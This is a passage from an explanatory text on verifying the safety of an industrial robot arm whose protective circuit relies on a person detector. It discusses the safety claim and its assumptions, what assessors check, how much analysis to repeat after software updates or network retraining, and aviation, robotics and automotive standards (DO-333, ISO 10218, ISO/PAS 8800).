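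In 60 of the 4,000 random approaches (1.5%), the circuit triggers an emergency stop because the network is too slow or misses the worker. That amounts to about three emergency stops a day, which the factory accepts. The rate is a measure of lost production, since the worker is safe in each case.

The factory relies mainly on the manufacturers' guaranteed limits for the circuit's delay and the arm's braking time. It uses the 300 real tests to check that the installation meets those limits.

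The safety report can then make this claim:

> Nobody can come within the arm's reach while the arm is moving, provided that (1) nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s; (2) the scanner detects every person within the 1.0 m line; (3) the circuit sends a stop command within 0.1 s of a detection; (4) the arm stops within 0.5 s of the command; and (5) the circuit prevents the arm from starting while the scanner detects anything within the line. This holds for any version of the scanner software and person detector that cannot affect the circuit, the scanner's raw signal or the arm's brakes. We also searched for hazards by simulation, and found and corrected one. We found none in a further 6,000 guided runs, but these runs do not establish a failure rate.

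If carts had to pass closer than 1.0 m, the circuit would stop the arm too often to be practical. The factory would then have only the network's sampled failure rate, which is too weak as evidence for a machine that can injure someone. The money would be better spent on a fence than on more simulation.

### What an assessor should check

A reviewer of such a report can begin with its assumptions. The report should label each one as enforced by equipment, proved, supported by measurements, or simply believed by the analyst. In the factory's claim, the circuit enforces the fifth condition, while the walking speed is a belief about people, supported by a standard that doesn't cover running. Assumptions about perception deserve particular attention because researchers often leave them out.

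The assessor can quickly test whether the proof depends on the component as the report describes by asking for a second check in which the component never does anything useful. If the proof still succeeds even though nothing else protects the worker, the model probably leaves out the danger.

The report should also describe how the analyst looked for missed alarms, because a count of false alarms shows only that somebody examined the model's warnings. The assessor needs to know how many runs tested behaviour that the model classifies as safe, and whether that search used the same list of possible actions as the model. The analyst can ask a colleague to plant a few faults, as Huck's group did, and see whether the process finds them. Failing to find a planted fault reveals a weakness, although finding all of them doesn't show that the process would find faults nobody thought of.

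If the report turns search results into percentages, the assessor should check that they come from random sampling. When 10,000 randomly sampled runs produce no failure, they support an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure probability, but the same result from a tree search supports no bound. Even with random sampling, the assessor should ask where the inputs came from, which version of the simulator produced the results, and how well the simulator matches the real machine.

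### When a component changes

Suppliers update software and engineers retrain networks, often several times a year. The amount of analysis they have to repeat after each change depends on what the evidence was about.

| Evidence | After a software update | After retraining a network |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with the unrestricted stand-in or an independent monitor | Check that the interface and the separation are unchanged | The same |
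| Weakest assumption for the rest of the system | Keep it, but show again that the component meets it | The same |
| Learned automaton | Repeat the learning and conformance tests | Repeat if the network is part of the learned system |
| Output bounds calculated from weights | Repeat if the inputs to the network change | Repeat |
| Surrogate for the camera | Repeat if image processing changes | Compare commands and paths again |
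| Measured error rates and deadlines | Collect new samples | Collect new samples |
| Known failures | Replay all of them | Replay all of them |

Even a small update can require repeating the whole analysis. A one-line change in the scanner software could add a state that the old tests never reached, and retraining changes most of a network's weights. The old results can still save time. For example, the analyst can use the old automaton as a first guess and correct it through testing. Waga suggests doing this for families of similar systems but leaves it to future work.

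New samples must not have influenced the network they test. If the retrained network misses three of the 299 recorded approaches and the engineers adjust it until it passes all of them, those approaches no longer show how it will do on others. The factory needs another 299 to make the same claim.

The factory's own claim would still hold after either kind of update, provided the circuit remains separate. The factory would only have to replay the known failures and measure again how often the circuit has to intervene. But a new arm with slower brakes would invalidate the calculation behind the 1.0 m line.

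Proofs about source code often take little effort to repeat, because a computer can rerun them after each change. Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Airbus built its proof tool into its normal development process. Proving properties of individual functions took the company less effort overall than testing them, particularly because it made maintenance easier.

### What the standards accept

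Aviation has the clearest rules for using proofs as evidence. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The December 2011 edition, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, is still current. The European regulator, EASA, recognises it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, and the US regulator, the FAA, lists it in its guidance.

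Moy and Ledinot explain that DO-333 lets developers replace some tests with formal verification. It accepts theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which calculates with sets of values much as a neural network verifier does. Testers normally have to show that their tests exercised all of the code. With a proof, developers instead have to meet four conditions:

- The proof covers each requirement completely, and they know, understand and can justify every assumption.
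- The requirements specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output.
- The code has no unintended connections between inputs and outputs.
- A review or other analysis finds no code that serves no requirement.

If the proof is about source code, developers must also show that the result holds for the program that actually runs. The standard does not allow unsound tools, so an automaton learned from tests couldn't replace a proof unless somebody justified the bound on its number of states, and a tree search would count only as testing.

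Airbus has used such proofs for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M, but it still tests timing, hardware and how the parts work together. Dassault Aviation tried them on flight control software for its Falcon jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the conditions that must hold even with abnormal inputs, and theorem provers handled the rest. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents worked examples for a flight guidance system, one for each of the three accepted methods. The engineers at Airbus and Dassault had the source code, so their successes provide little evidence about how well the methods would work on purchased software or neural networks.

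Rules for those components are still being written. RTCA (2026) lists a supplement for off-the-shelf and open-source software, DO-395, among its documents in preparation. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* lists the European version, ED-337, as a draft with a target date of June 2026 and a revision planned for June 2027. For machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

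ISO 10218:2025 is the current standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the cell around it, including cells that people share with robots. The company that builds the cell has to assess the risks, choose protective measures and then verify and validate them, for instance by inspection, measurement and practical tests. The factory's circuit would fit this approach well, because an inspector can measure its delay and the arm's stopping time. A person detector that had to provide the same protection would be much harder to validate.

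ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Developers who follow it make a safety argument, with evidence that extends from the training data to monitoring on the road. Proofs, sampled error rates and simulation results can all contribute to this argument, so the assessor still has to judge whether each one supports the claim based on it.
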